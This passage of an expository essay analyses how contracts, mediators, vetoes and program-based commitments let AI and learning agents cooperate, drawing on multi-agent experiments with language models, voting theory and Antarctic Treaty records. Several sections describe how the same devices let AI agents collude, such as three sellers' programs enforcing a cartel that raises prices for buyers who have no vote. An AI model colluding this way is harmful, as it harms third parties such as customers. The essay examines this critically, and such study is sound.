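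The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that includes a fine and a signing fee. The fine deters every agent from departing from the plan that produces W. The signing fee takes from each of the other agents exactly what it gains from the plan. (An agent that loses from the plan receives a payment instead.) The others are then indifferent between accepting and refusing, but in equilibrium they accept. If they refused, the proposer could win them over by leaving them a tiny gain, but it would always prefer to leave them a smaller one. It would therefore have no best offer, and an equilibrium requires one. A plan that produces less than W would earn the proposer less, so it never proposes one.

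In the prisoner's dilemma, W is 4 and the second agent would get 1 without a contract. The proposer can therefore combine the fine of 1.5 with a signing fee of 1 and get 3, leaving the second agent with the 1 it would get anyway. The second agent can't hold out for a share of the gain, even though its consent is essential, because the proposal is final and the only alternative is mutual defection.

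The proof also assumes that an agent accepts whenever it would gain from the contract. But if all the agents vote at once and each expects another to refuse, no agent's own vote makes a difference, so refusal by everyone is also stable. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in their version of contracting, it remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. Asking the agents one at a time would solve this, because the last to answer would know that its vote decided the matter.

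Unfairness is harder to remove. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers that a contract may contain, but warn that this could lower the total reward. Letting several agents make proposals during the game can also lose reward. An agent that proposes first may choose a contract that steers the game towards a situation in which refusing the next proposal would do it little harm. It then gets a better offer later, even if the agents lose reward along the way. Tossing a coin before the game to pick a single proposer would avoid this. Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma would then have an expected reward of 2, although the actual split would still be 3 and 1.

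### Contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents by reinforcement learning in five games to see whether the agents could learn to use contracts. The researchers designed the form of the contract for each game by hand and left the agents to settle the amount.

| Game | Dilemma | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay a fine to the others |
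| Public goods | Investments earn 20% for the group but lose money for the investor | Agents pay a fine for what they hold back |
| Harvest | Apples grow back more slowly where few are left | Agents pay a fine for eating apples in sparse areas |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river | The others pay for each piece of waste removed |
| Emergency Merge | Cars hurrying to a merge delay an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars to stay behind it |

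In Emergency Merge, each step of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and only 1 for a car, but a car has no reason of its own to give way. The best outcome for the group makes the cars slightly worse off, so they would agree to it only if the ambulance paid them.

The researchers compared contracting agents to agents trained separately, agents that could send gifts, and a single controller trained to maximize the group's total reward. They also tried two ways of training the contracting agents. The simpler one applied a standard learning algorithm to the whole process of proposing, voting and playing. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games but poorly in Cleanup with 4 or 8 agents. Early in training, the agents hadn't learned how to behave under a good contract, so they couldn't tell that it was good.

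The second method, MOCA, deals with this by training in two stages. For the first nine-tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to respond to each. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the prisoner's dilemma, MOCA reached the highest possible total with 2, 4 and 8 agents, whereas separately trained agents and gifting agents settled on poor equilibria. In the three more complex games, it matched or beat the single controller in almost every case. The controller had to choose actions for every agent at once, which became difficult in larger groups. MOCA did worse than the controller in the public goods game. In Harvest with two agents, separate training worked best, because the agents had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

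These results support the claim that selfish agents can learn to raise their total reward by signing contracts. They provide little evidence about how the agents would divide it, because the researchers report total rewards and the contracts on offer had no signing fee. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, no money changed hands when everyone cooperated, so the proposer had no way to take the whole gain. MOCA also weakened the veto during the second part of training to help the agents explore. It counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, even in groups of eight.

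### Early trials with language models

LLM agents can read a contract and respond to it without special training. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, tested this with GPT-4 agents in three of the same games. In each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose a contract, and all the agents voted on it. Contracts tripled the total reward in the prisoner's dilemma, raised it by 40% in the public goods game, and raised it by 33% in Harvest, where the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. The researchers ran each of the two simpler games only 10 times and each version of Harvest only 5 times.

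It is unclear how much these agents' right to refuse mattered. Yan and colleagues write that a contract needed unanimous consent, but in their paper's sample prompt they tell the agents that a majority is enough. In one public goods run, an agent rejected the contracts and contributed nothing, and the others began to copy it. When the researchers also let agents in Harvest choose whom to contract with and for how long, the agents performed worse, apparently because the contracts became too complicated for them.

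In another version of Harvest, only half of the agents could use contracts. Those agents earned 28.6% more than the rest, although the group still collected more apples than it did without contracts.

### Six models under four arrangements

Tewolde and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They tested six models on four social dilemmas, varying only the arrangement intended to help the models cooperate. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), all from 2025, and GPT-4o from May 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and tested every combination of models three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions.

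One game was the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 1. In the public goods game, each of three players could contribute one unit, and the contributions grew by half before the players shared them equally. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. Each got 10 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did.

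The fourth game, the traveler's dilemma, involves two sellers who each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 if they both chose 5, but each can earn more by pricing just below the other, and this reasoning leads them both down to 2.

The arrangements worked as follows:

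- **Repetition:** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent history. A fuller version also showed the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players could hand their move to a mediator, whose action depended on how many of them had done so.
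- **Contracting:** Players could sign a contract that attached a payment or a fine to each action. It took effect only if all of them signed.

A typical mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. This works like Tennenholtz's "match" program, except that the mediator checks whether both players have delegated, so they don't need to read each other's code.

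The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, and then all of them voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The models then decided whether to sign the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. In the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, players gain only if they all name the same plan, but the theorem leaves open how they settle on one. The vote solves this problem by having the models choose a single plan before they commit.

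In theory, all four arrangements can sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation or contracting lets the players reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if the game is likely enough to continue. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so experiments were needed to see which equilibrium the models would reach.

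### What the models did

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The overall scores come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the scores for each game are their average payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
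| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often. Contracting had the best overall score, but nearly all of its lead over mediation came from the public goods game. The two scored almost the same in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the trust game both mediation and simply repeating the game did better than contracting.

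Mediation is more fragile in the public goods game because there are three players. A good mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates, so one player that doesn't delegate can spoil the result for the other two. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. A good contract, once signed, makes cooperation the best choice for each player whatever the others do. Tewolde and colleagues found that 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game, and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma, would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case. In the trust game, the figure was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%.

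Mediators were less reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. But the players needed only one good proposal, as long as they could recognize it. In most combinations of game and arrangement, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. All players then signed the winning contract at an even higher rate, so players rarely blocked a deal by refusing to sign.

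The veto also did not always protect the players, since an agent has to be able to tell which contracts to refuse, or how to act under the ones it signs. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, although the margin of error was wide (±0.62). A player that refuses to sign and then defects always gets at least 1. The contract terms were the same for every player, so the payments cancelled out when all of them acted alike, and Claude could lose only by acting differently from the others. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 in the same game, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates.

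Because of these common terms, the experiments also don't test whether a proposer would take the whole gain, since a contract couldn't charge one player a signing fee and pay it to another. If contracts could do this, a capable agent might well leave a weaker one with only its payoff from mutual defection.

The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. Extra information about a partner's earlier partners made cooperation less common. The models were also less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives openly, whereas a player has to work out what a history implies. He adds that the study compares particular designs, and that reputation might do better if the players could first agree on how to judge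 one another.

The ranking also changes in the stag hunt, where each player wants to cooperate if the others will, so the only difficulty is trusting them to do it. Contracting averaged 4.33 points out of 5, better than no arrangement (3.67) but worse than every other arrangement. Both versions of reputation came close to 5. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B gained little or nothing from contracts in this game, perhaps because contracts add needless complexity to a simple problem of trust.

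The models' familiarity with the games may also have helped. The researchers removed the games' names and labelled the actions with codes, but in a sample of reasoning they reproduce, Gemini still recognizes "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Agents facing an unfamiliar problem in a real market may find it harder to write a good contract.

### When better-paid models spread

An average over six models includes some that play badly, which users would probably abandon. Tewolde and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if models that earned more gradually replaced models that earned less. Each model began with an equal share of the population, and in each of 1,000 steps its share grew or shrank according to how well it did against the current mix. The models themselves didn't change.

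| Arrangement | Equal shares | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no arrangement, the other models exploited GPT-4o until it died out, and the little cooperation there was disappeared too. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the models that cooperated with each other took over, and the score rose almost to the maximum. The method doesn't work for reputation, because the players change partners every round. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view, because it suggests that competition between AI agents can favour cooperation under the right rules, even when every agent is self-interested. The models' stated reasons are consistent with this, as they mostly cited their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do.

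The calculation also shows that the advantage of contracting over repetition may be temporary. Repetition, which needs no enforcement or third party, did almost as well once the weaker models had disappeared. But the calculation included only six existing models, so it did not test a new agent built to exploit the others.

### Players without a vote

None of the four main games includes an outsider whom the players can harm, so a higher score always looks like an improvement. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that agents might use the same arrangements to collude, and Tewolde lists harm to third parties among the questions for future work.

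The traveler's dilemma is close to a case of this kind. Its players are two sellers who "cooperate" by both charging the highest price. Contracts raised their average payoff from 2.19 to 4.13, and mediators raised it to 4.00. The game has no payoffs for customers, so the higher payoffs count as a success, but customers in a real market would pay more.

In the market with three sellers, the outcome depends on who may refuse the contract. If only the sellers are parties, the highest total reward is the cartel's profit of 3,600. Under Theorem 3.1, the seller that proposes the contract would keep 1,800 and leave the other two with 900 each, which is what they earn by competing. The buyers' surplus would fall from 4,050 to 1,800. If an agent acting for the buyers must also accept, the parties' total is highest when the sellers offer 120 units at a price of zero, which creates a surplus of 7,200.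 The buyers would have to compensate the sellers for their lost profits of 2,700 and would still have up to 4,500 left.

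## Mutual vetoes: protection, deadlock and capture of the gains

Contracts keep agents cooperating by attaching fines and payments to their moves. An action veto works more directly, because it lets an agent block a move that would harm it. A decision veto gives each member of a group similar protection against the others, but it can also leave the group unable to decide or let one member take most of the gains.

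### Blocking another agent's move

Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3, the first agent gives the second the right to block its defection and asks for nothing in return. The second agent will block the first from defecting and then defect, so the first gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had without granting that right.

The grant is safe if it takes effect only when the other agent grants the same right. If both agents offer this conditional grant, each blocks the other's defection and both get 2. If only one does, neither veto takes effect and both defect. An agent can't lose by making the offer, and it gains 1 if the other agent makes it too.

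A veto differs from a ban because its holder can waive it in return for payment. Suppose the first agent asks for permission to defect while the second stays bound to cooperate. The first would gain 1 and the second would lose 2, so the first can't offer enough. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, the first agent would gain 3, and it could pay the second 2.5 for a waiver. Each would end up with 2.5, more than the 2 they get by cooperating. In general, agents trade a waiver only when the buyer gains more than the holder loses, that is, when the waiver raises their joint payoff.

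Mutual vetoes can therefore protect cooperation where one-sided payments fail. When a lone defector gets 3.5, an agent can profit by committing to defect and paying the other 1.1 to cooperate. If the other agent has a veto, it can refuse the 1.1 and keep the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation. The first agent gains only 1.5 by defecting, which is too little to pay the other to allow it.

The three sellers can protect their cartel in the same way, with each letting the others block any output above its share of 20. A seller that raised its output to 40 would gain 400, but the other two would lose 400 each, so its gain wouldn't cover the 800 it would have to pay them to waive their vetoes. No increase in output would gain a seller enough to pay for the waivers, because the sellers' total of 60 already earns the highest joint profit.

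If one seller sold 40, the buyers' surplus would rise by 1,400, from 1,800 to 3,200. The total gain, counting everyone, would be 1,000, and the buyers could easily cover the 400 that the seller is short. But they have no veto and no part in the bargaining. Mutual vetoes protect whatever benefits their holders. Here that is a high price, but if the three agents managed fishing fleets, the same vetoes could stop them from emptying a lake.

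### Unanimity as protection

Agents that share a budget or set a common quota also need a way to decide as a group. If they require unanimity, every member has a decision veto. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known defence of this rule. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side they will be on in future votes.

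Such a person weighs the harm from decisions that go against them against the time and effort of reaching agreement. If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street at public expense, the town would spend far too much on roads, because each resident would pay only part of the cost of their repairs. This harm shrinks as a decision requires more people's agreement, and it disappears under unanimity because nobody has to accept a decision that leaves them worse off. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. The person chooses the rule that minimizes the total of the two. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could do them serious damage, such as a change to their property rights.

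Under a unanimity rule, a change that would hurt someone can still pass if those who gain compensate those who lose. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding homes. If clean air is worth more to the residents than it costs to clean the smoke, a tax on the residents can pay for the factory's equipment and leave everyone better off. This is the same trade as selling a waiver.

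But the example also shows that unanimity favours whoever benefits from the status quo. The residents have to pay for clean air because the factory is already polluting, and they never consented to the smoke. A veto protects people from new decisions but not from harm that continues when there is no decision. Rae (1975) went further and argued that a universal right of consent is impossible.

Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that unanimity also lets each voter try to claim the entire gain, because each has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)". Under a less strict rule, the group can turn to someone else if a member demands too much. Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn members to get the best terms under unanimity, and they suggest that bargaining in large groups might take unlimited time and effort.

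### When members can ignore a vote

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, argue that unanimity may be the best rule a group can sustain if it cannot make its members comply with decisions.

In the model, a joint action succeeds only if every member takes part, and success brings each member a benefit of 1. In a two-member example, taking part reduces a member's payoff by 0.5 if it favours the action and by 1.2 if it opposes it. If the two disagree and still act, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, for a joint gain of 0.3. Before knowing which side they will be on, both would therefore want a rule that they act whenever at least one of them is in favour. But a member that turns out to be opposed can avoid the loss of 0.2 by staying out.

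Whether the members comply depends on how much they value the future. Suppose that each is equally likely to favour or oppose every new proposal. If they act whenever at least one is in favour, each gains 0.2 per round on average, compared with 0.125 under unanimity. A member that breaks the rule saves 0.2 now but loses that average gain in every later round if the two never act together again. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Complying pays if

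0.2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.2,

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. If δ is lower, only unanimity survives. It needs no threat, because the group acts only when every member wants to.

Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority rule in stable organizations that make decisions often, since their members have more to lose from a breakdown. They also expect it among members with similar interests. Such members agree more often, so they value future cooperation more and are more willing to accept an occasional defeat. In the model, an organization that can admit new members may switch from unanimity to majority rule but never back. The European Union, for instance, has moved from unanimity to majority voting in several policy areas.

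Maggi and Morelli find that when someone can enforce a group's decisions, some form of majority rule is almost always best for members who don't know which side of future votes they will be on. AI agents with working commitment devices would therefore have less reason to require unanimity, since a contract that fines members for ignoring a vote would provide this enforcement. But an agent that already expects to be in the minority most of the time has good reason to keep its veto.

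### Why a veto player makes a division stable

Vetoes can also stop a group from endlessly renegotiating how to divide a fixed prize. A division is in the core if no coalition could break away and give all its members more. When each coalition wins either the whole prize or nothing, the core contains at least one division if and only if some player has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without that player.

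To prove this, first suppose that there is a veto player and that it gets the whole prize. No coalition can win without it, and it can't do better than it already does, so no winning coalition will break away. Now suppose that there is no veto player. Then, for each agent, the others can win the prize without it, and they will break away unless they already share the whole prize, leaving that agent with nothing. To prevent any breakaway, every agent would have to get nothing, which is impossible because their shares add up to 1.

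*Coreness of Cooperative Games with Truncated Submodular Profit Functions* (2018) proves a close variant for coalitions that succeed only if their value reaches a threshold. In this variant, a stable division can also exist without a veto player if every coalition is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone.

A similar result holds when agents choose between policies instead of dividing a prize. Suppose three agents decide by majority. The first ranks three policies X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two agents prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X, so a majority always wants to change the policy. If any change also needs the first agent's consent, the group can settle on X, because the first agent will block any move away from it.

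*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) sets out a theorem by Nakamura that covers the general case. The theorem uses the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If each agent's preferences contain no cycles, a stable choice is guaranteed only when there are fewer options than this number. For three agents under majority rule, the number is three, so a stable choice is guaranteed with two options but not with three. A veto player belongs to every winning coalition, so a stable choice exists for any finite list of options.

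These theorems don't show that a stable outcome is fair, or even that the agents will reach one. If every agent has a veto, every division of the prize is in the core, since nobody's share can rise unless someone else accepts less. The agents still have to agree on one division, and each can hold out for the one it prefers.

### When one agent has the only veto

A single veto can be much worse for the other agents than no veto. Suppose three agents share a prize of 1, and the first can impose any division with the support of one other agent. They start with a third each. The first agent offers the second 0.4 for its support, keeps 0.6 and leaves the third with nothing. The third agent will now support a division that gives it 0.1 and the first 0.9. The second agent would then get nothing, so it has to accept less than 0.1 to get a share. The second and third agents keep underbidding each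 other until the first has the whole prize.

If the agents divide a new prize every round, patience can protect the weaker two. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) analyze a plan that gives each agent a third of the prize every round. If any coalition imposes a different division, the first agent gets everything from then on. The first agent can offer either of the others at most the whole prize for one round, followed by nothing. Averaged over all rounds, with later rounds discounted, this offer is worth 1 − δ, while keeping to the plan is worth 1/3. Both weaker agents therefore refuse the offer if δ is at least 2/3. The threat is credible because, once the first agent gets everything, no coalition that includes it can make it better off.

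Patience makes many divisions possible, not just an equal one. With a δ of 0.9, the agents can sustain any division in which each winning coalition gets at least 0.1. They can therefore split equally, give the first agent everything, or give it nothing.

The protection fails if the first two agents can pay each other secretly. When everyone can see the payments, the plan can set different punishments depending on who paid whom, so that at least one of the two always loses by joining a breakaway. When the payments are secret, the punishments can't depend on them, so the two agents can share any gains and losses and act like a single player that can always claim the whole prize. Ali and Liu prove that the third agent then gets nothing, however patient the agents are. If the first agent can make secret payments to both of the others, it takes the whole prize in every round.

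Public payments aren't always better for outsiders, though. In Ali and Liu's model of a labour market, public information about wages helps firms hold wages down, because they can punish any firm that pays too much. Workers can use the same information to hold wages up. When only the employer and employee know the wage, neither scheme works and competition sets the wage.

Binding contracts could undo the equal division even if every payment is public. Ali and Liu assume that agents can't commit to their future behaviour, so if the first two agents break away, the second risks the first taking everything afterwards. A binding contract that gave them 0.6 and 0.4 in every future round would remove that risk. Both would earn more than the one-third share they get under equal division, and the third agent would get nothing.

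### Private information and many vetoes

Giving every agent a veto makes it harder for one agent to take everything, but the group may fail to agree at all. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent, where only each agent knows its own gain or loss, which is independent of the others'. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group adopts a worthwhile change falls to zero as the number of agents grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the change is worthwhile.

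Payments don't solve the problem. Suppose a change would bring an agent either a gain of 3 or a loss of 1, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The group could charge the agents that gain and compensate those that lose, but an agent that gains can claim to lose and collect compensation instead of paying a charge.

Let *g* be the probability that the change goes ahead if an agent admits that it gains, and let *l* be the probability if it claims to lose. An agent that really loses needs expected compensation of at least *l*, or it will use its veto. An agent that gains would get 3*l* + *l* = 4*l* by lying, so the group can charge it at most 3*g* − 4*l* for telling the truth. Because gains and losses are equally likely, the charges can cover the compensation only if 3*g* − 4*l* is at least *l*, which means

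*l* ≤ 0.6*g*.

An agent that claims to lose must reduce the chance of the change by at least 40%. With two agents, this is easy, because the change always goes ahead if an agent admits that it gains, and half the time if it claims to lose. In a large group, one agent's claim barely affects the decision unless the group sets the threshold for approval so high that the change rarely happens. The table gives the results for different group sizes.

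| Number of agents | Change benefits the group overall | Change passes without payments | Highest chance of passing with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0% | under 2% |

Mailath and Postlewaite assume that agents can keep their interests private. AI agents might do better if they could prove to one another what a change is worth to them, for example by revealing part of their code or instructions. An agent that gains from the change couldn't then pose as one that loses. But it might stay silent in the hope of compensation, so the group would have to treat an agent that reveals nothing as one that gains.

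Private information can also decide who benefits when there is only one veto holder. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer that can keep making offers until the veto holder accepts one. Imagine a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, with the status quo at 0. The proposer wants 100, and the veto holder's ideal is either 40 or 75, but the proposer doesn't know which. Each prefers policies closer to its ideal. A veto holder with an ideal of 40 accepts anything up to 80, while one with an ideal of 75 would accept even 100.

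The proposer might start by asking for 100 and lower its demand after each refusal. A patient veto holder with an ideal of 75 then has reason to refuse, because it expects an offer of 80 soon. Keeping its ideal secret therefore removes most of the proposer's bargaining power. But the proposer can also start with a low offer, just under 50. A veto holder with an ideal of 40 accepts, because it knows that the next offer will be 100, which it would reject. One with an ideal of 75 likes 100 about as much as 50, so it waits. After a refusal, the proposer knows that the veto holder's ideal is 75 and can insist on 100.

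If there is a 75% chance that the ideal is 75, the low first offer leads to an average policy of about 87.5, which the proposer prefers to settling for 80. Both bargaining patterns can be equilibria, so veto rights alone don't determine who captures the gains. Ali and colleagues suggest that the outcome may depend on which bargaining norm the two sides expect to follow.

### Agreement by consensus

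Many international bodies adopt a proposal if nobody objects, which is a weaker requirement than everyone voting in favour. Casper van Elteren and Maria Kleshnina model this rule in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*. A member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. It may stand aside because it mildly favours the proposal, would gain nothing by blocking it, or would lose future cooperation if it did, and the official record looks the same in each case.

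Suppose the proposer can choose how demanding a measure is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each member vetoes anything above its own limit, so the group can adopt nothing above the lowest limit. If nine members would accept 0.9 and the tenth only 0.3, the group can adopt at most 0.3. Ten members with limits of 0.4 could adopt a stronger measure, even though nine of them would accept much less than the nine in the first group.

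A proposer can avoid a veto by asking for less, but this flexibility can undermine threats. Van Elteren and Kleshnina consider two members that take turns proposing measures. A measure of strength *x* gives the proposer *x* and costs the other member *x*, while a veto costs the member that uses it 0.5. If only the current round mattered, the other member would accept a measure of up to 0.5. But if any veto leads both members to pass only empty measures from then on, and δ is 0.8, a member will accept up to 0.9, because it expects to gain the same amount when its own turn comes.

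But the members have no reason to carry out this punishment. During it, the proposer could ask for 0.5 instead of passing an empty measure, and the other member would accept because it would lose just as much by vetoing. The threat becomes credible if the rules allow only the full demand of 0.9 or an empty measure, and a fee for changing the proposal can also make it credible. The higher figure isn't necessarily better for the pair, because each measure in this model only moves payoff from one member to the other. The figure reflects how much the members will tolerate rather than how much they gain together.

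The researchers also tested whether simple learning programs would find credible rules. In each round, one program proposed either a modest or a demanding measure, and the other supported it, stood aside or vetoed it. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs for two million rounds each. When another round was very likely to follow, the programs agreed in 95.1% of the final rounds, but only 0.3% of the pairs had learned rules that formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Most faults arose in situations the programs rarely met. For example, punishment took up 0.1% of the final rounds, so the programs had little chance to learn how to behave during punishment.

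This result depends heavily on the programs' starting expectations. When they started out optimistic, agreement fell to 76.6%, but 38–39% of the pairs learned credible rules. Agreement was also more robust than the 0.3% figure would lead one to expect. When the researchers restarted the original pairs in the middle of a dispute, 28.1% of the programs changed how they would act during punishment, yet measures passed with a member standing aside as often as before. A flaw in a rule matters only if an agent finds and exploits it. These simple programs rarely did, but a more capable agent might, if it can reason about situations it has never met.

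Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared their model with the record of the Antarctic Treaty, under which each country with decision-making rights can block a measure. They classified 366 proposals from meetings since 1991. The countries adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements (220 of 276) at the meeting where they were submitted, but 38% of proposals for new arrangements. Adjusting for subject, period and type of proposal narrows the gap from 42 to 28 percentage points.

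One explanation is that a revision usually requires less of countries than a new arrangement, so every country is more likely to accept it. But many revisions follow a fixed schedule of reviews, and countries can revise only what they have already agreed on. Much of the difference may also reflect delay rather than permanent deadlock. Among proposals the researchers could follow for two more meetings, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals led to a formal measure. After adjustment, the gap was about 10 percentage points, and in some checks it was no longer clearly different from zero.

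Individual cases include both compromise and deadlock. Countries first proposed a marine reserve in the Ross Sea in 2012 and adopted it in 2016, after changing it to address objections from China and Russia. The sponsors of another reserve, in East Antarctica, cut their plan from seven areas to three, but it was still a draft in 2025. In 2022, all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, but the countries still hadn't agreed on it in 2026. China opposed this protection, yet in 2025 it co-sponsored a revised plan for a single penguin colony.

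The Antarctic record also qualifies Maggi and Morelli's argument that unanimous decisions need no enforcement. They assume that everyone who lets a decision pass wants to carry it out. A country that stands aside to avoid a dispute may not want to, and countries can also delay approving a measure at home. The treaty members adopted binding rules on tourism insurance in 2004 and on environmental liability in 2005, but neither has come into force yet.

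The effect of a veto depends largely on what happens when a proposal fails. A single fleet can preserve a fishing quota that stays in force until every fleet agrees to change it. But if the quota expires each year and needs unanimous renewal, a single fleet can end it or demand a larger share in return for its vote. The sellers' cartel would be safer from such demands if its output limits had no expiry date, because a seller would then need the consent of the other two to leave.

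## How the same commitments sustain a cartel

Courts don't enforce cartel agreements, so a member can cheat without fear that the others will sue. A commitment device, however, can enforce even unlawful agreements, which is the starting point for the second view of these devices.

### A cartel written as a program

Suppose each of the three sellers from the earlier market leaves its output to a program that can read the other two programs before it acts. All three submit the same program:

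*Sell 20 if both of the others run this program. Otherwise, sell 30.*

This is Tennenholtz's "match" program with quantities in place of cooperation and defection. When all three sellers use it, each earns 1,200. If one seller submits a different program, the other two programs sell 30 each, and that seller's best response is to sell 30 too and earn 900. It can't earn the usual 1,600 from cheating, because that requires the others to keep selling 20.

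Two sellers can't gain by leaving together either. If the third sells 30 units, the pair can earn at most 2,025, by selling 45 units between them at a price of 45. Inside the cartel they earn 2,400.

The punishment is also believable because it is ordinary competition. The sellers still have to settle on the program, since competing at 30 each remains an equilibrium, but they all prefer the cartel and can talk beforehand.

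### The same cartel without commitment

Sellers that can't bind themselves have to rely on punishment in later rounds. Suppose that each sells 20 as long as everyone has done so in the past, and that all three sell 30 forever after anyone cheats. A loyal member earns 1,200 every round. A cheat earns 1,600 once and 900 in every later round. If δ is the discount factor, loyalty pays when

1,200/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,600 + 900δ/(1 − δ).

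Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1,200 ≥ 1,600 − 700δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Less patient sellers take the extra 400 now and lose 300 in each later round. As in the prisoner's dilemma, sellers that know when the last round will be can't sustain cooperation.

Slow detection makes the cartel harder to sustain. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the cheating seller earns 1,600 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 4/7, which requires a δ of about 0.76. Adding sellers also makes the cartel harder to sustain, because each gets a smaller share of its profit and gains more by cheating. With *n* sellers, the lowest δ that sustains the cartel is (*n* + 1)²/[(*n* + 1)² + 4*n*].

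| Number of sellers | Profit in the cartel | Profit from cheating once | Profit under competition | Lowest δ without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 720 | 1,296 | 400 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 360 | 1,089 | 119 | 0.75 |

With the program, no seller can earn the cheating profits, so δ no longer matters. Ten sellers that meet only once can sustain the cartel, because a seller that submits a different program earns 119 instead of 360. Commitment therefore removes the need for patience, repeated dealings or a quick way to catch cheats. But the sellers do need to be sure that the programs they read are the ones that will run.

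### Promises to customers

Firms made conditional commitments about prices, often to their customers, long before they had software to carry them out. A price-matching guarantee promises to match any lower price a rival offers. A most-favoured-customer clause promises a buyer that nobody else will get a better price, sometimes with a refund if the seller cuts its price later. Salop (1986), in *Practices that (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Co-ordination*, identified such clauses as a way for sellers to keep prices up, even though they look like favours to the buyer.

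A market with two sellers, taken from Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, shows how price matching can do this. The sellers offer similar but not identical products at no cost. Near the prices that matter here, each sells

1 − its own price + its rival's price.

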